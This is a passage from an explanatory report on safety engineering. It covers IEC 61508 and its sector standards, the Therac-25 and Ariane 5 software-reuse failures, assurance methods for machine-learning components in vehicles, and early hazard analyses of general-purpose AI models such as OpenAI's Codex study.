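- a group safety standard covers a family of similar products that concerns more than one committee;
- a product safety standard covers one product, or one family of products, within a single committee's field.

Machinery safety standards have three tiers. ISO 12100 gives general principles for designing safe machines, ISO 13849 covers the control systems of many kinds of machine, and other standards deal with single types such as presses. A standard for one type of machine should refer to the higher tiers where possible and add only what that machine needs.

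The first four parts of IEC 61508 are basic safety publications, which IEC committees have to use wherever practicable when they write standards for their own fields. If a product has its own standard, the requirements apply only if the committee responsible refers to them or copies them into that standard. IEC also leaves it to these committees to decide which level a given function needs, because the decision requires detailed knowledge of the application. Companies can apply IEC 61508 directly where no suitable sector standard exists, and makers of sensors and controllers use it for parts they sell to many industries.

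### What each sector rewrote

| Sector | Main standards | Grades, from least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Process plants | IEC 61511 | SIL 1 to 4 |
| Machinery | IEC 62061 | SIL 1 to 3 |
| Machinery | ISO 13849 | Performance level a to e |
| Railways | EN 50126, 50128 and 50129 | SIL 1 to 4 |
| Nuclear plants | IEC 61513 | Category C to A |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Automotive SIL A to D |
| Aviation software | DO-178 | Level E to A |
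| Medical software | IEC 62304 | Class A to C |

The process industry stayed closest to the generic standard, IEC 61508. The United States had a version for the industry in 1996, two years before IEC 61508 itself, and IEC 61511 followed in 2003. IEC 61511 uses the terms of people who design and run plants, and it largely leaves the design of new devices to IEC 61508.

Machine builders needed a different way to choose a level. HSE paid for a method designed for machine control systems, and IEC's committee accepted it for an annex to IEC 62061. Machinery also has a second scale, in ISO 13849. The railway standards kept the four levels but put more weight on the safety case. Under EN 50129, a supplier can write one case for a generic product, such as a signalling controller, but the railway still needs another for its use on a particular line. Nuclear engineers adapted the generic standard in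 IEC 61513, one of the sector standards listed in Omron's *What Application Sector Or Subsystem Standards Based On IEC 61508 Are There?* (2025). They grade functions by their importance to plant safety.

Car makers changed how the grade is calculated. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, bases it on the severity of the possible injury, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver or others can avoid the harm. The last factor has no close equivalent in the reactor example, where nobody can avoid the harm once the vessel bursts. The standard also provides for components that suppliers develop before they know which vehicle will use them.

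Aviation had its own software guidance, DO-178, before the generic standard existed. The first version dates from 1982, and developers used it within a system in which an authority approves the whole aircraft. *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) places the generic standard among industrial applications, as distinct from aerospace and military ones. Medical equipment also had its own series, IEC 60601, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excludes equipment that complies with that series. The separation appears to be more institutional than technical, since IEC's 2004 guide lists both flight controls and radiotherapy machines as systems that IEC 61508 could cover.

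Their separate histories did let both fields avoid the problem Bishop identified. DO-178 sets a software level by the effect a failure would have on the aircraft and attaches no failure rate to the level. IEC 62304 originally required developers to assume the software would fail, then grade it by the injury that could follow. Developers in both fields follow stricter requirements where failure would be worse, but they do not have to claim a failure rate they cannot measure.

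All these standards start from possible harm, set requirements to match, and require more rigorous work as the stakes rise, but their grades are not interchangeable. An A is the most demanding grade for aircraft software and nuclear functions, but the least demanding for cars and medical software. Even standards that use the term "SIL" derive the levels in different ways. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, finds that none of them explains the concept satisfactorily and that developers often misuse it as a result. A buyer who sees "SIL 3" on a component needs to know which standard the supplier used and what the component has to do.

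### The third edition

IEC is now close to replacing the 2010 text. Its committee released a first draft of the third edition for comment in October 2022. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) warned that parts of the draft would make some people "very unhappy". National committees voted on a later draft between February and May 2025. Voting on the final text closes on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for IEC (2026) on a site that tracks standards. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

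The new edition will clarify the difference between the level a function needs and the systematic capability a component has achieved. It will also add requirements for the independence of the people who check the work and for retesting software after a change. The draft that IEC (2025) put to the vote keeps the four levels, the limits on what engineers may claim and the 2010 wording on systematic failures, so Bishop's objection still applies.

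The 2025 draft also divides artificial intelligence into classes according to how well existing safety methods can deal with it. The standard would cover the first class without additions and the second with extra requirements from a separate specification. For the third class, the draft says only that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it.

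## Reused software: components built without a known use, 1985 to today

Under IEC 61508, engineers start from a particular installation and work down to its software, but in practice they often start with software they already have. Reuse saves money, and code that has run for years without trouble looks safer than new code. In two well-documented accidents, one in a hospital and one near a launch pad, engineers trusted code because of its record on a different machine.

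### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

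AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and then the Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. Both were versions of older CGR machines that could run without a computer, and both kept the standard hardware interlocks, which physically stop the beam if something is in the wrong position. AECL did not duplicate all of these interlocks in the Therac-25 and relied more on software instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code. AECL also reused Therac-20 routines to handle the electron beam.

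X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times that of electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbs much of the energy. Electron mode has no such filter, and magnets spread the weaker beam over the treatment area. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the electron position, almost nothing would protect the patient.

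On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the entry and pressed return through the remaining fields, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. But the program had already read her first entry and begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. Because she finished the correction within that time, one part of the program kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable to the electron position. Leveson and Turner found no sign that anything checked whether the two matched.

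When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed far too small a dose because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue, just as the patient was trying to get up. He died five months later. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000.

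AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died after three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce the fault at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

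Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, traced the same fault in a Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students started, the machine blew fuses and tripped its breakers, sometimes three times a week. The students made many typing errors and corrected them in unusual ways. None of this endangered patients, because protective circuits outside the computer kept the beam off.

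The reused code was therefore safe only if separate hardware would stop the beam when the settings did not match. Nobody at AECL seems to have recorded that condition. The programmer left little documentation, and the quality assurance manager did not know that the machine contained Therac-20 routines. Leveson and Turner report that AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 fault tree, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. In the same analysis, AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

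Reuse was only one of the causes of the Therac-25 accidents. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not show that the switch had failed. It then told hospitals that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and staff in Yakima, Washington, relied on that claim when they ruled out an overdose there. A different software fault caused the last accident, also in Yakima. A program written from scratch might have contained both faults.

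The missing interlocks probably mattered more than the origin of the code. AECL's eventual remedy included a separate sensor for the turntable and a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation. According to Leveson and Turner, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error. But he was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

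### The first Ariane 5 flight

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The official account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 used practically the same unit as Ariane 4, with much the same software. Part of this software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it also ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a halt in its last few seconds. The crew had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two units would stay alike.

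The failure then unfolded in five steps:

1. As the rocket accelerated, the alignment software calculated a value related to its horizontal velocity. That velocity built up five times faster than on Ariane 4, so the value grew much larger.
2. The software tried to convert the value to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too big, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later, because both ran the same program.
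4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned sharply, aerodynamic forces tore it apart, and its self-destruct system fired.

The alignment software would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The designers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 per cent. They reasoned that those three values were physically limited or had a wide margin. Ariane 4's flight path did keep the horizontal value safely below the limit, but on Ariane 5 the value exceeded it while the alignment software was still running. The project's partners had agreed to leave the value unprotected,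 but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no direct reference to their reasons in the source code. The alignment unit's specification also gave no limits on the unit's use.

The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of that specification. The supplier never tested the unit against that flight path, and engineers used software models in place of the real units when they simulated whole flights. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. It also criticised the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, although this failure was systematic.

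The Therac-20's code contained a mistake that its hardware concealed, whereas the Ariane unit did what its specification required but was used in a different rocket. Leveson and Turner consider accidents caused by coding errors fairly unusual. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements. She gives no count to support this, but Ariane fits her claim, because more careful checks that the unit met its specification would not have saved the rocket.

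### Writing the assumptions down

In both cases, one group of engineers relied on a condition that the next group did not check. Standards now treat these conditions as assumptions of use. A component's maker states them, and a buyer must meet them for the maker's safety claims to hold.

Medical standards also cover components whose makers have stated nothing. IEC 62304, first published in 2006, calls these "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. The Therac-6 code would probably have counted as the second kind. If a software failure could injure someone, the device maker must state what the component has to do and what hardware and software it needs. The device maker must also record the exact version and check any published list of known faults for ones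 that could create a hazard. This leaves nearly all the work to the device maker, and a fault list can include only faults that someone has found.

ISO 26262 gives more of the work to the supplier of a "safety element out of context", a component developed without a known vehicle. The supplier makes assumptions about what a vehicle will require of the component and what will surround it, then develops the component to meet those requirements. The carmaker later checks the assumptions against the real vehicle. If an assumption is wrong, engineers must show that the difference does not affect safety, or change the vehicle or the component.

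Under IEC 61508, the supplier passes this information on in a safety manual. The manual identifies the component's version and configuration, describes what the component does, and states the limits on its use. The supplier's evidence applies only to that configuration, used within those limits.

A useful assumption has to be specific enough to check. For the Ariane unit, it could have been that the horizontal value must stay between −32,768 and 32,767 while the alignment software runs. Ariane 5's engineers could then have calculated the largest value on the planned flight path, seen that it was out of range, and switched the alignment software off at lift-off. An instruction to "ensure safe operation" would have given them nothing to calculate. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board asked for every restriction on a unit's use to be made explicit to reviewers, and for flight path data to be included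 in specifications and test requirements. Engineers need that data to check whether a flight would stay within a stated limit.

These arrangements can still fail. A maker can only write down the assumptions it has noticed, and the Therac-20's engineers may have seen the protective circuits as just part of the machine. A buyer may accept a condition but never test it. An assumption that held at the first check can also fail after an update or a change of processor, and the failure may go unnoticed unless somebody checks again.

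### The electric motor

McDermid and colleagues object that analysing a component out of context is often harder than analysing it in context. Their example is a flat electric motor for cars, on which one of them advised. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one on each wheel. The supplier has to consider all four layouts, while an engineer working on a finished car has to consider only one.

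The effect of a motor failure depends on the layout. The car may pull to one side if a motor that drives a single wheel cuts out, whereas both wheels lose power together if a single motor on the axle does. A supplier can reduce the work by assuming one layout, but then carmakers with other layouts cannot rely on the analysis.

The authors base this objection on their experience and do not compare the cost of the two approaches across projects. A supplier with many similar customers might still save work overall. But the authors still found it difficult with the motor, which is a favourable case for reuse because it has one function and the layouts are few enough to list.

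### Linux in cars

An operating system has far more possible uses than a motor because it shares a computer's memory and processor time among whatever programs someone chooses to run. Suppliers have long sold certified operating systems, such as QNX, for control computers. Linux is harder to certify because thousands of people wrote it for general use, mostly without a safety standard in mind.

In May 2025, Red Hat, which sells supported versions of Linux, announced that its In-Vehicle Operating System had been certified as a safety element out of context. The certificate is for level B, the second lowest of four, under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. The Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) describes the product as the Linux kernel, the core of the system, plus a few subsystems, and gives the control of brake lights as an example of a level B function.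 It also quotes the certificate's wording, "capable for use in ASIL B applications", which does not mean that any car running the system is safe.

Red Hat reached this point in stages. exida, the firm that assesses the product, announced a level B certificate for the Linux maths library alone in *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification* (2024). Red Hat then reported evidence of "freedom from interference", meaning that a fault in one program cannot disrupt another. A carmaker needs this to run entertainment software on the same computer as driver assistance, an example from *Red Hat Achieves Milestone With ASIL-B Certified In-Vehicle Operating System* (Murrali, 2025).

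The certificate covers only the operating system, according to CentOS, a Linux project that Red Hat sponsors. Hardware vendors are responsible for certifying their hardware, and carmakers for certifying their own use of the system on that hardware. Red Hat's engineers carry out extra checks on each reference hardware platform before every release.

The certificate is good evidence that engineers can sometimes assess software without knowing its final use, but weaker evidence about how safe the software is. The assessor, exida, helped Red Hat develop the method for dealing with existing open-source code and then judged that method. The certificate also came before the system's full release, which Red Hat planned for the third quarter of 2025, so it did not rest on years of use in customers' cars.

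The certificate is also consistent with Leveson's argument that nobody can determine safety by looking at software alone. Red Hat's claim depends on conditions that a carmaker has to meet, and the carmaker still has to assess the vehicle. The certificate gives the carmaker a documented starting point, which buyers of SOUP do not have.

### The curse of flexibility

What Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility" underlies many of these cases. Materials and manufacturing costs limit what engineers can add to a physical machine, and late changes are expensive enough to make them reconsider. Software has few such limits, so engineers can add functions until nobody fully understands how they interact, and they can move a program to a new machine without rebuilding it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board similarly wrote that software's flexibility "encourages highly demanding requirements", which lead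 to programs that are difficult to assess.

Ariane 5's alignment software served no purpose in flight. A rocket builder would have removed a metal part like that to save weight, but the code weighed nothing, so it stayed. AECL used the same flexibility of software when it replaced hardware interlocks with computer checks in the Therac-25. This flexibility also makes some repairs easy. The Ariane 5 inquiry board's first recommendation was to switch the alignment software off after lift-off.

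The two accidents do not show how often reuse goes wrong, because nobody has counted the reused programs that work well in new machines. Leveson and Turner say that rewriting software may be safer in many cases, but new code brings new mistakes, and neither accident shows which risk is greater. Both accidents show that a good record in one machine can depend on something outside the software, such as a protective circuit or a slower rocket.

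These cases are less informative about technologies with many more uses. The Therac-25's program and the Ariane unit each had a defined job, and an engineer who knew what to look for could check the broken assumption with a circuit diagram or a flight path. Linux has many more uses, but its developers can still specify what should happen when a program requests memory. General-purpose AI models have no such fixed function, and Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has used Leveson's argument to criticize them. Their developers can also state assumptions about use, but few of those assumptions will be as easy to check as whether a number stays below 32,767.

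## Machine learning with one defined task, 2015 to 2024

A pedestrian detector in a self-driving car has one task, which it learns from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. The developers collect images, label the people in them, and train a neural network until its outputs match the labels well enough. Ariane 5's engineers could have found their mistake by comparing a number in the program with the planned flight path. The detector's developers can't make a similar check, because no line of code in a neural network defines a pedestrian.

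Safety engineers accepted machine-learning components only for one task under stated conditions, and they required evidence that the model did the task well enough in those conditions. Much of this work came from automated driving.

### The operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The domain might include motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h, and exclude city streets and snow. The vehicle also needs to detect when it is about to leave the domain, so that it can stop safely or hand control to a driver.

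A whole domain is too broad for one hazard analysis, so engineers split it into scenarios. They take each scenario through the usual sequence, from hazard analysis to checks on the finished system. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, outlines this process in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025).

| Scenario | Hazard | Conditions to test |
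|---|---|---|
| Approaching a pedestrian crossing | The car does not slow for someone about to cross | Children, wheelchair users, people partly hidden by parked cars |
| Changing lanes on a motorway | The car moves into the path of another vehicle | Motorcycles, spray, fast traffic from behind |
| Stopping at a red light | The car enters the junction on red | Low sun behind the signal, branches in front of it |

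Dietterich contrasts this with the usual practice in machine learning, where developers gather as much data as they can, often data collected for another purpose. Such a dataset may have millions of images of empty motorways and very few of wheelchair users at crossings. A model trained on it could have a high average score and still be dangerous in one scenario.

### Hazards with no fault present

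The car industry's main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk even when the camera, computer and program all work as designed. The rental cars that disabled themselves on a ferry had the same kind of problem.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these hazards and attributes them to "functional insufficiencies" of two kinds. The specification may leave something out, such as what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. Or the equipment may not perform well enough, as when a camera cannot pick out a dark coat against a dark road.

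An insufficiency causes harm only when the car meets a "triggering condition", such as dusk in the dark coat example. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, engineers look for these conditions by starting from the system's specification and operational design domain and working through the ways people will use the car. They improve the design where a condition could lead to a hazardous event, then run scenario-based tests to estimate the remaining risk. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of are the hardest to address, because engineers cannot write tests for them.

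The standard applies to emergency braking and similar systems, and to every level of driving automation from basic assistance to full self-driving. It covers misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks. ISO decided in October 2025 to revise it, and a second edition is at an early stage.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

ISO 21448 deals with the whole vehicle function. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), written at the University of York, provides a method for the learned component inside that function, and for similar components in medicine and other fields. The method has six stages. Developers finish each stage by writing an argument that its evidence is good enough, and the six arguments together make up the component's safety case. Many of the examples concern a pedestrian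 detector.

**Scoping.** Engineers decide what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, a pedestrian detector must identify people on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. This requirement would apply whatever technology the detector used. It can be less strict if another sensor or a human driver provides a backup.

Engineers turn safety requirements into something they can measure in the model's output. A car's detector, for example, might have to place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and recognise that a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do both in any light the car will encounter and whatever the person's pose. Average accuracy is not enough, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30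 mph.

**Data management.** The data do much of the work that a written specification does for ordinary software, so they need requirements too. They must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a system that recognises 43 types of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

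Developers will rarely have images of every relevant case, but they can list the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. The balance of the training data also matters. DeepMind used data that came 93.6 per cent from men to train a model that detects acute kidney failure, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

During model learning, developers train several candidate models, test them on data they did not use for training, and record why they chose one. If the best candidate fails in bright sunlight, developers usually can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code. They may have to collect more images in bright sunlight and retrain it.

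**Verification.** A separate team tests the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen. The team keeps this data secret because developers who knew the test images could fix those particular failures and leave the general weakness in place. The testers concentrate on difficult conditions and try to make the model fail. They can also use mathematical proof, but its results may be hard to interpret. For example, an engineer can learn little about how the model performs in rain from a proof that its answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06.

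During deployment, engineers install the model in the vehicle, test the two together, and monitor the assumptions behind the safety case. If the detector is safe only in daylight, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. This improves on a written assumption of use, which a buyer may forget.

Engineers also have to design the vehicle to tolerate some of the model's errors. In one example, a detector with a target of 80 per cent accuracy examines several consecutive frames, and the car accepts the majority answer. If errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same light, so whatever hides the person in one frame may well hide them in the next. Because of this common-cause failure, like those described earlier, the real benefit could be much smaller.

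AMLAS requires developers to state their assumptions and what they have left out. It does not specify how much evidence is enough, and it leaves the vehicle's own safety requirements to the wider safety process. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models trained on labelled examples before deployment. Engineers have since applied it in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

### UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and the ISO/IEC work

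Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the electrical testing organisation, published UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and includes long lists of topics the case should cover. The lists help because a company can unknowingly leave a hazard out of its own argument. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who led the work with UL, calls the standard a set of requirements and lessons learned. The third edition, still the latest in June 2026, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Regulators decide separately whether a vehicle may use public roads.

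ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, connects the car industry's standards to machine learning. It covers hardware faults, systematic errors and inadequate outputs from AI in production vehicles, and describes properties that developers can use as evidence of safety. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies it to an example, a learned object detector. A publicly available specification (PAS) has a lower status than a full international standard. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered projects for two parts of a full standard, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning.

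Work that applies to all industries is less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes a planned series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will set requirements for all three cases. Voting on a draft of the series' third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

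### Thirty thousand trials

Suppose that developers want to show that their detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the detector would have a 0.9999 chance of passing any one trial, and a chance of 0.9999ⁿ of passing n independent trials in a row. For 95 per cent confidence, the developers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

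0.9999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

They therefore need about 30,000 trials without a miss. If their test plan allows for one miss, they need about 47,000.

The trials have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but if they all show the same few people on the same street, they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. The trials also have to come from the same conditions as real use, in the same proportions. More generally, Dietterich points out that machine learning's statistical guarantees hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates on cases the data barely cover.

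An illustrative example shows how badly a result can mislead. Suppose that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. In 30,000 daytime trials, it has about a 74 per cent chance of making no mistakes. The operator then extends the service into the evening, and a fifth of the pedestrians now appear after dark:

0.8 × 1/100,000 + 0.2 × 1/100 ≈ 1/500

The detector has not changed, but its failure rate is now 20 times the limit that the test seemed to establish. The test result is still correct for daytime, but it provides no evidence about the detector's failure rate at night.

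Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to extend the domain. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and the number of beds. When a ward fills up and admits only the sickest patients, its patients differ from those the developers tested the model on. Retraining causes a similar problem, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

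Splitting the domain into scenarios helps developers find weak spots, but it requires many more test images. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 separately for each of the 16,856 road sign combinations would take about 500 million images. The difficult images from AMLAS verification cannot replace the 30,000 trials, because they deliberately over-represent rare conditions. They help developers find weaknesses, but developers also need a representative sample to estimate how often the model will fail in use.

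Dietterich proposes a further check that depends less on how often each condition occurs. Developers take two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and look at how far the model f departs from a straight line between its answers to them:

max |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂))|, for α between 0 and 1

If a model predicts a stopping distance of 20 metres at one speed and 24 metres at a slightly higher speed, its prediction for the speed halfway between them should be close to 22 metres. A prediction of 35 metres would suggest that the model has learned something odd. Dietterich warns that the available methods for checking this may not scale to large models. The check also works better for speeds than for photographs, because a blend of two street scenes is not a scene a car will ever encounter.

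### Where a single task still causes trouble

Dietterich thinks these tools can bring machine learning into the ordinary safety process, but mainly for hazards that engineers already know. A car will eventually encounter something that nobody included in a scenario. Software can flag unusual inputs, and it has improved a great deal over the past decade, but no method is guaranteed to catch everything new. Dietterich therefore wants operators to count anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts someone.

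Some near misses are hard to count. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car kept its distance, so its log records no problem. To recognise the near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Dietterich says the mathematics for this exists but AI still needs practical methods.

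The organisation that runs the system can change too. Dietterich follows Leveson in treating safety as a control problem, in which the controller includes the operator's staff, regulators and elected officials. Budget and staff cuts weaken that controller, and systems tend to drift towards the edge of what is safe. A detector that passed its tests may become more dangerous if the company later cuts the team that reviews its near misses, and more testing before release would not reveal this.

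For the same reasons, Dietterich argues that design is never finished. Engineers who optimise for cost, weight and power tend to produce systems that withstand the hazards they planned for but are vulnerable to others. He wants developers to keep the whole design process, including the alternatives they rejected, ready to resume when a new hazard appears. He offers no trial of this proposal. It would also be expensive, since each redesign could require new data, new verification and another 30,000 trials.

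These difficulties all arise with a component that has one task and a written operating domain. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no defined operating domain except in narrow applications, and that frequent changes in the technology alter both what a system covers and the harm it can do. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has proposed extending operating domains to general-purpose models.

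## Hazard analysis of general-purpose AI models, 2022 to 2026

When one language model summarises many kinds of documents, the same error can cause different harms. If the model leaves out one line of a clinical note, and that line records a severe penicillin allergy, the omission could kill the patient. Leaving one line out of a loan file could lose the applicant a mortgage, if the line explained that their late payments were the bank's own mistake.

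Since 2022, a few research teams have tried established hazard analysis techniques on general-purpose AI models, and each had to decide how much of the model's use to include. An analyst who studied only the model could predict that it would sometimes leave out information, but not the consequences.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained further on public code so that it could write programs from instructions in ordinary English. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI looked for the hazards of offering Codex through an API, an interface that lets other companies build a model into their own products.

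The team tested what Codex could do before looking for hazards. Engineers who analyse an infusion pump already know roughly what it can do and how it fails, but nobody knew this about Codex. It handled problems with two or three related variables but did poorly with four or more. It failed when several processes had to run at once and share data correctly. Whether the code was right often depended on a single word in the instructions.

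OpenAI's team then searched for hazards under six headings, ranging from the applications people might build to the law, defence and the environment. The team added discrimination, incitement to violence, and errors of judgement that make someone's life worse to the usual severity scales, which cover death, injury and damage. Their examples include software that invisibly discriminates between loan applicants, and false information that people rely on for medical decisions.

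"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" (2022) rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination determined what OpenAI should do about the hazard.

| Decision | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Stop operations and fix the problem immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
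| Acceptable after management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

In one of the three sample entries, a programmer's code already contains a bug, and Codex may continue it with more bugs. The team rated this hazard 2B and expected security tools, documentation and further training to reduce it to 2C, which would still need a decision from upper management. Another entry covers hostile groups using Codex to help build weapons. The team rated this risk 1E because Codex could write only short, tightly specified programs. Since the rating is valid only while that limitation lasts, they asked for continuous testing of the model's abilities.

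Under the same table, the summarising model needs two ratings, because a single rating would be too strict for the lender or too lenient for the hospital. If analysts judge that serious omissions are "occasional" (C) in both places, the severity of the harm still differs. A missing allergy can cause a death, so the hospital's rating is 1C and it has to stop using the model. The lender's omission is a consequential error for a few people, so its rating is 3C and managers may accept the risk.

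The likelihood ratings are the least reliable part of the method. The team often had no data on how often a hazard would occur, so they relied on a qualitative guide and their test results. For example, they rated biased output "probable", but Khlaaf rated the same hazard "occasional" in an informal illustration a year later. In the table, that one-step difference changes the response from stopping operations to asking management. The published paper also omits the full list of hazards for lack of space, so outsiders cannot check how much the analysis covered.

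### What practitioners thought of FMEA and STPA

In the summer of 2022, researchers at Google, McGill University and elsewhere interviewed 30 people at six companies about whether failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) would suit their work (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2022, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*). The interviewees, who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, were eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten.

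The participants liked the structure. Their companies had no common definition of risk, and the amount of assessment a product received often depended on the team and its deadline. But one product manager said the techniques were so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants also doubted that product teams would spend time on work that could delay a launch.

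Other doubts were about the technology. FMEA starts with a list of functions, and one researcher pointed out that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries inside it. Another said that nobody could tell whether some future harms were 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely. Participants also questioned how either technique would work on a system with no defined application, or with many, and gave text-to-image models and large language models as examples.

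None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, and they were reacting to a five-minute explanation, so the interviews are better evidence about obstacles inside companies than about how well the techniques work. Even so, a safety engineer would raise the same concern about undefined uses. Rismani and colleagues agree that an analysis made for one context may not hold in another, and call for more work on general-purpose systems.

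### Text-to-image models

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models used by professional artists. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who had developed or evaluated such models. They used each technique to analyse three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and an artist's use of that product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses.

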